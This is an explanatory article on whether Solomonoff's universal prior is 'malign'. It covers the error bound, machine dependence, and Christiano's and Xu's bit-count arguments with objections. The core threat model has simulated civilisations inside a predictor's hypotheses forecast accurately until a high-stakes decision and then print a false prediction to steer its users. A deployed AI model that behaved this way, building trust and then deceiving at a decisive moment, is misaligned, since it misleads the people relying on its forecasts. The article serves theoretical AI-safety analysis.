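# Malign priors: whether a reliable and non-malign prior over possible worlds can be specified or verified

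## What a prior over possible worlds is

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to competing hypotheses before seeing any evidence. In a prior over possible worlds, each hypothesis describes a whole world, or at least everything the reasoner will ever observe. Philosophers use such priors to study how anyone can learn from experience, and computer scientists use them as an idealised model of machine learning. Ray Solomonoff published the best-known general one in 1964. Researchers call a prior malign when it gives too much weight to worlds whose inhabitants make predictions in order to manipulate whoever relies on those predictions.

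### Two hypotheses and one update

A predictor is any person or system that uses a prior to make forecasts. Suppose a predictor watches a stream of bits and considers two hypotheses: each bit comes from a fair coin, or every bit is a 1. It starts out 99% confident in the first hypothesis and 1% confident in the second. It then sees ten 1s in a row.

Under Bayes' theorem, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed bits under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to one. Ten 1s have a probability of 1/1,024 under the coin hypothesis, so its product is 0.99 × 1/1,024, or about 0.00097. They have a probability of 1 under the all-ones hypothesis, so its product is 0.01. Rescaling gives the posterior probabilities, which are 91% for all-ones and 9% for the coin. To forecast the eleventh bit, the predictor averages the two hypotheses'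 predictions, weighted by the posterior, and gets a probability of about 96% for another 1.

The starting probabilities matter a good deal. If the predictor had given all-ones only a one-in-a-million chance, ten 1s would have raised it to about 0.1%, and it would have taken about twenty to make the two hypotheses equally likely. More evidence eventually corrects that kind of mistake.

Under a third hypothesis, the first ten bits are 1s and every later bit is a 0. Like the all-ones hypothesis, it gives the data a probability of 1, so updating leaves the odds between the two as the prior set them. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, observes that for every model, someone can construct a rival that matches it on the whole past and differs from it at some future date. Until that date, the odds between the model and its rival depend only on the prior.

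### Programs as hypotheses

A predictor meant to work in any world needs a list of hypotheses that leaves out as little as possible. Solomonoff proposed using every computer program. This requires a programming language, or formally a universal Turing machine U, which is an abstract computer that can imitate any other computer. U reads a program, which is a string of bits, from left to right and prints bits of output, never erasing what it has already printed. Each program is the hypothesis that the predictor will observe exactly the bits that the program prints.

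The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest program for it. Solomonoff's universal prior weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, writes the resulting probability that the observations begin with a string x as a sum, which in simplified notation is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output on U begins with x.

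The sum leaves out any program that only adds extra bits to the end of one it already includes. M(x) is also the probability that U's output starts with x when its input is an endless tape of fair coin flips. A particular 30-bit program appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^(−30), because all 30 flips must match the program's bits.

After seeing x, the predictor calculates the probability that the next bit is 1 as M(x followed by 1) / M(x). This follows Bayes' theorem, since programs that contradict the observations are eliminated and the rest keep their relative weights. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can sum to slightly less than one.

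Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a slight difference in length between two hypotheses makes an enormous difference in their prior odds. A program ten bits shorter than another is favored by about a thousand to one, and a program twenty bits shorter is favored by 2^20, or about a million, to one. Twenty bits is less than a computer file normally uses to store three letters of English.

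Worlds with genuine chance fit the same scheme. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves that running U on random code is equivalent to drawing a set of probabilistic laws and then drawing a history from those laws. The weight of a set of laws is the total probability of drawing any of its encodings. A short encoding gives a large weight, as does a very large number of longer ones.

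### The error bound

The main reason to take the universal prior seriously is a bound on its errors, which can be proved in a few lines. The errors are measured by logarithmic loss. If the predictor gave probability q to the bit that then arrived, its loss is −log₂ q bits. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, ten bits for 1/1,024, and zero for certainty in the right answer. The probability of a sequence x is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the losses on x add up to −log₂ of the probability of x.

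Let μ be the true hypothesis and K its description length. A random tape begins with the shortest program for μ with probability 2^(−K), and from then on U behaves as μ does. Therefore

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x).

Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K.

The predictor's total loss exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the beginning by at most K bits, however long the sequence runs. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the same proof for any weighted mixture of hypotheses, with −log₂ of the true hypothesis's prior weight in place of K.

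If the true hypothesis is deterministic and has a description length of 1,000 bits, the predictor can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times. Each time adds at least one bit to its total log loss, which cannot exceed 1,000 bits. For worlds with chance in them, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) reports a result that Solomonoff proved in 1978. The squared gap between M's probability and the true one, averaged over the histories that might occur and summed over all time, stays below K ln 2 plus a constant. Because this total is finite, the gaps must shrink towards zero. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that prediction succeeds once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of whatever generates it.

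How reassuring this is depends on K. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Hutter concedes that a bound of a million total errors is nearly useless, and he gives a sharper one. The expected future loss is at most about the description length of μ given the observations so far, plus the bits needed to write down the current time step. If the first observation reveals most of the world's structure, few errors remain. Neither bound determines which predictions the loss falls on.

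### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation assumed that μ has a program. If no program generates the true world's probabilities, K is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound. The assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses is called realizability. The universal prior makes this assumption about as weak as it could be, because it covers every computable world, but the true world might not be computable. Sterkenburg recalls the statistician Mark Schervish remarking that, so far as he knew, nature does not share statisticians' computational limits.

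A weaker guarantee holds even if the world is not computable. The inequality holds on every sequence and with any computable hypothesis in place of μ, true or false, so M never does worse than a computable forecaster by more than that forecaster's description length. But if every computable forecaster does badly, M may do badly too.

No computer can run this predictor. Sterkenburg presents a short version of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by querying the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the program that generates the sequence would have predicted it perfectly. But the predictor loses at least one bit at every step, so no computable predictor can have the guarantee that M has.

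Someone can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight when its output reaches x. But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and Sterkenburg proves that this ratio cannot be approximated even from below. Estimates of the ratio do converge, but nobody can be sure that the latest estimate is better than the one before. Any computable substitute that a real system uses gives up the guarantee for all computable worlds.

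The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine U. For any other universal machine V, an interpreter of some c bits lets U simulate V, so every program for V becomes a program for U that is at most c bits longer. A second interpreter does the same in the other direction. By this result, called the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine changes description lengths by at most a constant that is the same for all hypotheses. On a long enough sequence, the constant becomes negligible per bit of data.

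The constant may still be large. If each interpreter is 1,000 bits long, one sequence's shortest program can be twenty bits shorter than another's on one machine and hundreds of bits longer on the other. The definition also allows a machine that prints a chosen sequence whenever the input begins with a 1, and otherwise ignores the first bit and runs the rest as U would. On that machine the chosen sequence has a one-bit program and at least half of the prior. Young notes that a poor enough machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg points out that the average description lengths per bit on any two fixed machines converge as the sequence grows, but that for a fixed sequence the choice of machines can make the difference in description length arbitrarily large.

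### Finding the observer

A complete hypothesis needs both a program that generates a universe and a rule for where in that universe to read the predictor's data. This rule is called the locating information, or bridge rule. It is needed because the predictor receives only a single stream of data, say from a camera, and the program alone does not predict what an observer at any particular place will see.

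Hutter splits a hypothesis into two programs. One generates the world from its initial conditions and laws. The other takes that world as input and extracts the observations, so it must specify the observer's position, orientation and perceptual abilities. He compares hypotheses by the combined length of both programs.

Leaving out the second program leads to absurd results. For example, a tiny program can print the whole numbers in binary, one after another, as a single endless string (1, 10, 11, 100, and so on). Somewhere in that string is a complete digital record of our universe, along with every other finite record. As a theory of everything, this program is extremely short but useless, because stating where our universe lies in the string takes about as many bits as the record of the universe.

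Specifying a location takes far fewer bits in an ordinary physical world. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so specifying the Sun's place in a list ordered by date of creation takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that a plain program for known physics would fill about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might be a tenth of that.

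These are rule-of-thumb figures, and 111 bits is surely too few, because it leaves out the instructions for recognising a star or a person in the raw output of a physics simulation and for turning what a person sees into a string of bits. Hutter regards the amount of such information as tiny compared with the differences in predictive power between theories, which seems right for choosing between theories of physics. But 111 bits corresponds to a factor of more than 10³³ in prior weight. If two hypotheses contain equally long laws of physics, the length of the locating information determines which has more prior weight.

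### What the theory justifies

In a March 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg accepts the theorems but doubts much of what people have concluded from them. His central observation is that the proof of reliability uses only the fact that the universal prior gives every hypothesis in its class some fixed positive share of the weight. Other positive weights would yield the same kind of bound with different constants, so the bound gives no special support to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. He adds that the same family of priors has other mathematical representations that lack the neat interpretation in terms of program length.

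Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. At most a thousand programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so in an infinite list, nearly all the long programs must have very low probabilities. But we can still rank the first billion programs in any order.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* defends a bias towards simplicity by deriving it. The paper assumes only that some program generates our world and, because we don't know which, treats the program's code as uniformly random. A bias towards simplicity follows, and predictions still converge on the truth even if an adversary chose the code. The derivation is sound, but "uniformly random code" means something different on each universal machine, and the paper acknowledges that the theory is quite sensitive to this choice. Without a reason to prefer one machine, the argument still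 depends on an arbitrary choice of machine.

Solomonoff hoped that his universal prior could serve as a "gold standard" for practical prediction systems. Sterkenburg replies that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the universal prior, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on computation. Advice to approximate the prior therefore rules out no computable method. He recommends treating the prior of any real system as a substantive assumption that suits some worlds and fails in others, and working out which worlds it suits.

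If he is right, a figure such as "a million to one" follows from the choice of prior and is not independent evidence about which worlds are likely. Nobody would then have to accept strange conclusions just because the universal prior implies them, but anyone who changed the weights to avoid them would have to defend the new weights too.

Paul Christiano argued that some short programs may describe worlds whose inhabitants make accurate predictions to steer whoever relies on them. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* expands on this work. The problem is whether anyone can specify a prior that predicts reliably and gives these inhabitants too little weight to change an important prediction or decision, and whether anyone can verify that a given prior does so.

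## Estimating how much weight manipulators could hold

Manipulators can hold serious weight in the universal prior only if some program that contains them is about as short as the honest hypothesis, which describes the predictor's world as it is. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such programs exist. The post drew a long series of replies, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) lists several of them. Christiano's argument depends on bit counts that nobody has measured, so every figure below is a guess.

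### Christiano's argument

Christiano imagines that people in 2020 point a camera at the world, feed its bits to a predictor that uses the universal prior, and rely on the predictions for decisions with large economic stakes. The honest hypothesis for these bits is fairly long because, although its laws of physics may be short, it also needs a good deal of information to locate the camera's data. A shorter program could therefore produce the same bits in another way.

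Such a program might run a large universe with simple laws for a very long time. Christiano expects that life would appear somewhere in it, and that some of this life would have preferences and spread until it controlled most of the universe. He guesses that a Turing machine with only two to four internal states could probably run a universe rich enough for this.

The inhabitants study physics for perhaps a billion years and discover that their laws are extremely simple in a certain programming language. They can then infer that a universal prior defined in that language gives noticeable weight to their universe, and that the bits the program reads out of their universe count as a prediction. If they control those bits, they can influence people in other worlds who act on the prediction. If one civilisation in a thousand tries this, requiring that the inhabitants do so adds only about ten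 bits to the length of the hypothesis.

The civilisation still has to work out which bits the program reads. The program contains a rule for extracting data from its universe, the same kind of locating information that the honest hypothesis needs. The inhabitants cannot observe this rule, but they can rank the possible rules by length and try to control the places that the shortest ones would read. Christiano's example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed local rule. If the grid started with a single live cell, a very short extraction rule would read the cell at that position.

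In a later exchange with a critic, he described the effort in more detail. The civilisation runs high-energy experiments that never occur in nature, arranges star-sized clumps of matter and builds enormous numbers of cameras, all to carry the same message. It never finds out whether this worked. Most possible reading rules stay beyond its control, but most also fail to read any given camera on Earth. The civilisation only needs the rules it controls to have more combined weight than the rule that reads our camera.

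A rule that starts reading at the beginning of the universe would output ages of noise before anyone could interfere, so the rule has to start later. A late start can be specified briefly, because some huge numbers have very short descriptions. The rule could also wait for a short trigger pattern that would not arise by accident. The honest hypothesis has to specify a starting time too, namely when the camera was switched on, so only the difference in length between the two specifications matters.

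To decide what to print, the civilisation next simulates many other worlds and looks for people who use a universal prior to make important decisions, concentrating on those whose programming language gives the civilisation's own universe a short description. It chooses one of their data streams and prints it bit by bit. If it chooses ours, its output matches the data from our camera, and updating on our observations eliminates nearly every other hypothesis but not this one.

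The civilisation predicts accurately until something important and hard to reverse depends on a single prediction, and then it prints whatever serves its own ends. A program that prints ten 1s and then switches to 0s must encode the number ten, but the manipulators' program doesn't have to encode when to switch, because the inhabitants work that out themselves. The program contains only the physics that produced them and the rule for reading their output.

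### From a civilisation to a share of the prior

A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let c be the number of bits it takes to specify a universe, a reading rule that its inhabitants control, and the fact that they try to influence predictors. Suppose that they choose to imitate data stream x with probability q(x). Their weight on x is then

2^(−c) × q(x).

If the honest hypothesis for x has a description length of h bits, its weight is 2^(−h). The manipulators have more weight when

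c + log₂(1/q(x)) < h.

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick out our stream from all those the manipulators serve. If they divide their attention equally among a million streams, it is about 20 bits. Christiano thinks c is also very small. He finds it plausible that manipulators hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight that remains after setting aside programs that do nothing interesting, which would put c at 20 to 30 bits.

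He supports this with an argument about q, the actual distribution of streams that reach important predictors. By Gibbs' inequality, no other distribution gets a better average logarithmic score on streams drawn from q. A civilisation that imitates q should therefore gain weight, on average, against any fixed rival as the evidence comes in.

The inequality is sound, but it doesn't determine which hypothesis gets more weight for any particular predictor. The honest hypothesis for our camera would predict everyone else's data badly, but we update only on our own data, which it predicts very well. We still need to know whether c + log₂(1/q(x)) is less than h.

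Christiano later suggested a simpler comparison. The honest hypothesis might itself take the form "search through possible worlds for a data stream that matters to someone's decision, and pick one". Manipulators could copy the same distribution over important streams, and both sides would then need the same number of bits to pick ours. The remaining difference would be between the bits needed to specify "a pattern that an advanced civilisation can control" and those needed to specify "a data stream that matters to someone's decision". Christiano believes that the controllable pattern needs far fewer. His reasons are plausible, but nobody has written either program, and small differences in how they are written could change their lengths by dozens of bits.

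### Mikulik's narrower claim

In a July 2018 clarification listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an online index of writing on the subject, Vlad Mikulik defends a weaker claim than Christiano's. His premise is that for some data streams, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to print the stream is shorter than the honest program, which he calls the "intended generator". If so, the simulating program supplies most of that stream's prior probability.

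He considers two streams that begin the same way. One continues as the predictor's world really will, and the other has a false ending. Without manipulators, the false stream might need an extremely long program. But a reasoner who wants us to believe the false ending can find the shared beginning by searching through possible worlds, then invent the ending. The universal prior puts no limit on running time, so this search can take as long as it needs. The program only has to contain something that leads to a reasoner with the right goals.

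Mikulik finds it very plausible that some streams are affected but doubts that most are. He also points out that some reasoners would want to promote the true ending, so he doesn't claim that the false one must outweigh it. He worries that the forecast would depend on the balance of what various reasoners want and would provide little information about the predictor's own world. He is also unsure why a civilisation would put much effort into influencing the real universal prior if hardly anyone ever acts on it.

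One reader objected that a deceiver's program must contain everything needed to specify the true stream, plus an agent. Christiano replied that the honest hypothesis also has to specify a universe that can support life, so both hypotheses include this complexity. A camera that guides an important decision is no simpler to describe than any other object on Earth, but the manipulators can ignore all the unimportant objects, so they need fewer bits than the honest hypothesis to pick it out. If one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, the difference is about 50 bits. Christiano agreed that the outcome depends entirely on the additive constants, and he and his critics disagree mainly about how large those constants are.

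### Shorter by a detour

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Xu uses an invented programming language called python^10 to explain how the shortest program that outputs our camera's data could work by simulating another universe. The language is like Python, except that it deletes any letter or digit outside quotation marks that doesn't appear ten times in a row.

The command "print" takes fifty letters in python^10, where each letter of code is written ten times. But Python also has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. A programmer can use forty letters to write "exec" and put the rest in quotation marks as ordinary Python, with no repetition. This saves only one character for a program that prints "Hello, world!", but far more for longer programs, because each additional letter takes one character instead of ten. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacks,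 nearly all of the shortest programs would bypass it.

Xu then compares four ways of predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, our whole universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Simulating the whole universe takes vastly more computation than simulating the Earth, but it may take a shorter program, because the universe's starting conditions are probably simpler than the present state of the Earth. The program is shorter only if those simpler conditions save more code than the extra code needed to locate one typist in a universe. If the other universe is simpler still, and its inhabitants make our typist easy to find, the fourth program could be the shortest.

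The analogy shows that a detour can shorten a program, but not whether this particular detour does. We know that Python is more concise than python^10 because we can count the letters, and nobody yet has a comparable way to measure which of two universes is simpler to specify.

### Xu's estimates

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes a rare attempt to estimate the length of the manipulators' program. Xu starts with Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with simple rules and complex behaviour. People competing to write the shortest programs have implemented it in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the smallest figure, arguing that manipulators can concentrate on predictors whose language suits their universe.

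He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that fits in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps". The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. To allow for error, he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe that contains agents.

The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, because no one has shown that any pattern in an 8-by-8 square leads to intelligent life. Xu presents the figure as a guess and points to a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a related automaton, a 12-cell pattern that copies itself.

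Xu's range is also very wide, running from 80 to 8,000 bits, while Christiano's figure for the weight of manipulators works out at 20 to 30 bits. Hutter guessed that the shortest program for known physics might be about 16,000 bits long, which is 8,000 bits longer than the manipulators' universe even at the top of Xu's range. But if our own laws and starting conditions fit in 1,000 bits, a manipulators' universe of 8,000 bits would have negligible weight by comparison. Xu's range is therefore compatible with either universe outweighing the other by an astronomical margin.

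Xu next estimates that the predictor's observations already contain a megabyte or more of information when it makes an important decision. This information shows that someone is using a Solomonoff prior, that the decision matters, and which universal machine defines the prior. Xu infers that any program still in contention must be at least a million bytes long, which would leave the manipulators about a million bytes to specify a universe whose inhabitants have exactly the right interests.

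That inference looks wrong. A short program can print a very long string. If a program for physics plus some locating information generates all of the predictor's observations, it can match a megabyte of evidence while being much shorter than a megabyte. The megabyte would be a lower bound on program length only if the information were incompressible. Xu acknowledges "some cart-horse issues" with the estimate.

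The last two estimates concern how narrowly the manipulators can choose which predictors to target. Suppose a civilisation's laws have a short description on universal machine U and a long one on machine V. Predictors that use V give its universe so little weight that it gains almost nothing by targeting them, so it does better to imitate only the data that predictors using U receive. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that suits any given group of manipulators. Ignoring all the others lets the group give a million to a billion times as much probability to each data stream it does imitate, a gain of 20 to 30 bits. Writers on the subject call this gain the anthropic update, because the civilisation takes into account that its influence depends on being in a universe that the predictor's prior favours.

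Xu also guesses that about one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing, which adds another factor of a thousand, or ten bits. Together the gains come to 30 to 40 bits, a factor of between a billion and a trillion. Both increase q(x) in the formula above for important predictors that use a favourable machine. They don't affect c, and they are too small to help a civilisation whose universe takes a thousand bits too many to specify.

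The size of the anthropic update depends on how varied people's choices of universal machine are. If civilisations tended to choose from roughly the same few machines, manipulators whose universe has a short description on one of them would have far more predictors to target, and the update would be smaller. Xu's only argument for his figure is that it seems reasonable.

### Simulators who share our physics

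Much of the uncertainty so far comes from comparing our laws of physics with those of some unknown, simpler universe. A variant of the argument avoids this comparison by assuming that the manipulators live in a universe with the same laws as ours, though possibly different starting conditions. It also assumes that they run about a trillion simulations in parallel.

Such a hypothesis must contain the laws, the starting conditions and a pointer to the right data, and so must the honest hypothesis. Both contain the same laws, so the length of the laws cancels when the two are compared, whether it is 100 bits or 100,000. Only the differences in starting conditions and pointers remain.

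Picking one simulation out of a numbered list of a trillion takes at most 40 bits, since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. Finding the list takes additional bits. The honest pointer has to single out one camera among all the physical objects in a universe whose history was not arranged to make that camera easy to find. Simulators, by contrast, can put their simulations' output in the places the shortest reading rules are likely to read from, in whatever format those rules would read most easily.

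This version requires simulators who can reproduce our observations accurately, want to influence us, and can make their output much easier to locate than a camera, but it no longer requires intelligent life to arise from a few bytes of code. It also makes the manipulators' hypothesis harder to dismiss as a simple error, because a predictor inside one of those simulations would be right to believe it.

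### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They describe a case where the manipulators share our physics, and they keep the competing weights close so that the effect of each term is easy to see.

| Part of the hypothesis | Honest (bits) | Manipulators (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Laws and starting conditions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Where and how to read the data | 500 | 430 |
| One civilisation in a thousand tries | 0 | 10 |
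| Picking our stream from a trillion | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,480 |

The honest hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−1,500), and the manipulators' hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−1,480). If both have predicted every past observation equally well, updating doesn't change the ratio of their weights, so the odds stay at 2^20 to one, or about a million to one, in favour of the manipulators' hypothesis. If no other hypotheses remain, the honest one has a posterior probability of roughly one in a million.

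At the decisive moment, the honest hypothesis predicts a 0 and the manipulators print a 1. The predictor gives the 1 a probability of about 99.9999%. If a 0 arrives, the predictor loses 20 bits and permanently drops the manipulators' hypothesis, but the users have already acted on the prediction. The error bound holds even though this has happened, because it allows a total excess loss of up to 1,500 bits.

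The manipulators could also use up their lead gradually by randomising what they print. Each time they give the true next bit a probability of 1/32, they lose five bits relative to an honest hypothesis that was certain of it. They could do this four times before the odds became even.

A 20-bit shift in either total would produce a tie, and a larger shift would put the honest hypothesis ahead. The next table changes one term at a time.

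| Term | Value in the example | Value that gives even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest locating information | 500 bits | 480 bits |
| Manipulators' reading rule | 430 bits | 450 bits |
| Share of civilisations that try | 1 in a thousand | 1 in a billion |
| Streams the manipulators serve | a trillion | a million trillion |
| Manipulators' extra loss on past data | 0 bits | 20 bits |

Changing the length of the shared laws has no effect, because it adds the same amount to both totals. Without the anthropic update, taken here at the low end of Xu's estimate, the manipulators would have to serve a million times as many streams, and their whole advantage would disappear. If they also had to serve a thousand times as many unimportant decisions, the honest hypothesis would lead by about a thousand to one.

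The assumption that the manipulators and the honest hypothesis predicted past observations equally well is demanding. Suppose that the honest hypothesis predicts each bit with certainty and the manipulators give each correct bit a probability of 99.9%. They lose about 0.0014 bits per observation, so their 20-bit lead is gone after roughly 14,000 observations, which a digital camera records in a fraction of a second. Manipulators who guess at our observations from a rough statistical model would therefore lose nearly all their weight almost immediately. To keep it, they need a simulation that is practically exact or, where our world contains real chance, predicts at least as well as the honest hypothesis.

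The totals also don't show that several programs can make the same predictions. If a thousand separate groups of manipulators each had a 1,490-bit hypothesis and all printed the same bits, their combined weight would be about that of one 1,480-bit hypothesis. Groups with different aims would print the same bits for the past but different bits at the decisive moment, so their weights would add up only until then.

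The figures of 500 and 430 bits for reading the data are the hardest to defend. Christiano expects the real gap to be far larger than 70 bits. If the manipulators' reading rule took 100 bits, their lead would grow from 20 bits to 350, and no single change in the table to their motives or number of targets would come close to reversing it. If the rule took 500 bits, as the honest one does, the honest hypothesis would win by 50 bits, or about 10^15 to one.

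## Checking whether the argument goes through

The bit counts so far assume that manipulators can find people who rely on a universal prior, learn what those people observe, and get the right bits read out of the manipulators' own universe. Most published objections are that manipulators couldn't do one of these things, or wouldn't want to.

### Simulating someone who uses an uncomputable prior

In August 2024, in a question listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, the blogger nostalgebraist challenged a step that earlier presentations had skipped. Manipulators live inside a computer program, so they can simulate only computable worlds. The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable world uses it. The people they simulate can use at most a computable substitute. The manipulators can therefore influence the universal prior, but they cannot work out how they would want to influence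 it. They can study the substitute but may be unable to influence it.

Suppose the manipulators study a substitute anyway. If it resembles the universal prior, it runs many programs, including the one that computes the manipulators' universe. Their simulation of the predictor therefore contains a copy of their universe, which contains the same simulation again. Each layer also has to compute irrelevant galaxies and programs, so the copy runs far more slowly than the original. By the time the copy reaches the point where the predictor reads its output, the real manipulators have long since passed that point and can no longer change what they did there.

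They might escape this by reasoning about the copy's future without simulating every step. nostalgebraist grants that this could tell them where the predictor will read, since it is likely to read again from a place it has read before. Deciding what to print would be harder, because they would have to forecast the distant future of the predictor's world.

A further difficulty is that any practical substitute for the Solomonoff prior must produce answers in finite time, so it has to ignore or penalise programs that run for very long. A universe that evolves a civilisation which then simulates other universes is an extremely slow program. The people whom manipulators can simulate would therefore use priors that give the manipulators almost no weight.

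In an August 2022 post, Charlie Steiner described a way around the computability problem. He imagines a world that is computable except for an oracle, a hypothetical device that returns the universal prior's exact predictions. Manipulators can simulate this world up to the instant before someone first consults the oracle, because nothing uncomputable has happened yet. They note the data that this person is about to feed in, then write the same data in their own universe, followed by the continuation they want. For later consultations, they can branch over every possible answer, which adds one bit to their hypothesis's description for each bit the oracle returned. The honest hypothesis's description grows by the same amount, because the oracle's answers are effectively noise for any computable program.

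Steiner's method works for the predictor in Christiano's thought experiment, who has the exact universal prior by assumption. It does not help with the speed problem, which concerns predictors that someone could build. One commenter replied to nostalgebraist that good reasoners don't always prefer fast hypotheses, since physicists accept theories that would take absurdly long to simulate in full. Physicists can do this because they approximate a theory's consequences instead of running the full simulation, and a predictor that did the same could take a slow universe seriously. The speed objection therefore succeeds against predictors that run their hypotheses under a time limit, but it is much weaker against predictors that reason about them.

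### How much manipulators need to know

A more general worry underlies nostalgebraist's question. If one candidate in a search could predict the whole search, the searcher could run that candidate instead of searching. Manipulators are candidates in the predictor's search through programs, so they can steer the search only if steering it takes much less computing power than running it.

The same commenter replied that such gaps are common. For example, if a government recruits ten expert advisers, one of them can guess how the officials will decide whom to trust, and can learn the other experts' weaknesses, without building a copy of the government and hiring copies of the experts. Another commenter objected that the other nine can make the same guesses. They can, but the ten are then playing an ordinary game, and one of them can still play it better than the rest.

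The example makes a good case that manipulators need only rough knowledge of the predictor's method, but it doesn't show that rough knowledge of its data is enough. In the earlier bit-counting example, manipulators who gave each correct bit a probability of 99.9% lost a 20-bit lead after about 14,000 observations. An expert can win an official's trust despite the occasional mistake, but under the universal prior every mistake reduces the manipulators' weight.

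In reply, nostalgebraist questioned treating the manipulators' approximation as exact. Applied mathematicians often simplify a problem by setting a small quantity ε to zero. This works in a regular perturbation problem, where the answer for a tiny ε is close to the answer for zero, but not in a singular one, where any ε above zero makes the behaviour qualitatively different. For example, air with no viscosity would slide freely past a wing, but even slightly viscous air forms a thin layer that clings to the surface, and engineers who ignore this layer get the forces on the wing badly wrong.

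Here ε is the error in the manipulators' version of the universal prior. If the error is zero, the prior inside their universe is the same as the one outside, and the regress ends after one step. If there is any error, the people they simulate use a rougher prior, and the manipulators inside that rougher prior simulate people who use a still rougher one. Nobody has shown that this series converges. Manipulators also can't tell how large their error is, because a program can converge on the universal prior but no computable method shows how close it is at any given time. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) identifies a related tension. Defenders of the universal prior say that different universal machines lead to the same predictions given enough data, and also that computable approximations exist, but the approximations need not converge in the same way.

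The commenter thought the problem was probably regular. A chess program has to predict an opponent who is also predicting the program, and so on. Some programs cut this short by treating both sides' moves as random after a certain depth, and they still play well. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle also lets randomised machines reason consistently about one another. It does this by finding a fixed point, which is a prediction that remains correct after all the machines have reacted to it.

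A fixed point may carry no useful information. If a civilisation always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is 50/50. But if it has 2^100 possible actions and only two of them are consistent, the fixed points narrow the options by 99 bits. Both people arguing this point wanted a formal model of the situation, but neither had one. For predictors that approximate the universal prior, nostalgebraist's objection is unresolved.

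### Longer programs and rival manipulators

Another objection is that a program that keeps predicting correctly always has more weight than one that predicts correctly and then deviates, because the deviating program must be longer. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that this objection fails for manipulators, because their program contains no instruction to deviate.

If as many civilisations push a prediction towards 1 as towards 0, their efforts should cancel out, and civilisations that foresee this have no reason to manipulate it. Xu replies that the prior penalises description length so steeply that one simple universe may dominate, and that civilisations with different values will often care about different decisions.

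His point about dominance is weaker than it looks. A universe with a description ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight, but there are about a thousand times as many bit strings of that length, so many universes with longer descriptions could together match the weight of the leading one. Xu also suggests that rivals could coordinate. A hundred equally influential civilisations could each act with a probability of 1%, so that each expects a hundredth of the resources at stake. They could also bargain without communicating, if each could predict what the others would accept.

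Even if the manipulators didn't coordinate and their influences cancelled out, the predictor would still be unreliable. Suppose manipulators outweigh the honest hypothesis by a million to one, and they split into two equal camps that output opposite bits at the decisive moment. The honest hypothesis has only about a millionth of the weight, so the prediction comes out near 50% whatever the truth is. This doesn't steer the users, but it leaves them without a useful forecast at that moment.

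Competition could still remove the motive to manipulate the prior. In June 2018 a writer called X4vier argued that it would leave each civilisation with too little influence to justify the effort. Christiano answered that returns are low only if manipulators already hold most of the prior's weight. While the prior is benign, a newcomer has much to gain, so more civilisations should keep joining until manipulators dominate. This is a good answer if manipulation takes little effort; otherwise, civilisations could stop joining long before then.

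### The cost of trying

The universal prior ignores running time, but the manipulators need computing power to influence it. X4vier points out that they have to simulate many possible universes, decide which ones they care about, find the users of universal priors in them, and perhaps simulate their own universe to work out where someone might read it. They might prefer to use that computing power for something else they value, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

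Xu replies that a civilisation has to do most of this work only once and can then use it for a huge number of target universes, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. Steiner adds that a lot of computation doesn't require a long program. One short program runs every possible program a few steps at a time, and so eventually carries out every computation. A commenter answers that this program takes an enormous time to reach most computations, and manipulators need the results before anyone starts reading their output.

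Christiano concedes that if matching our data requires an exact simulation of our history, the simulation could take so many resources that the true universal prior would be benign once it has updated on real data. He doesn't think this would protect an agent that only reasons approximately about the universal prior, because the agent would be no better than the simulators at telling whether a simulated history was exact.

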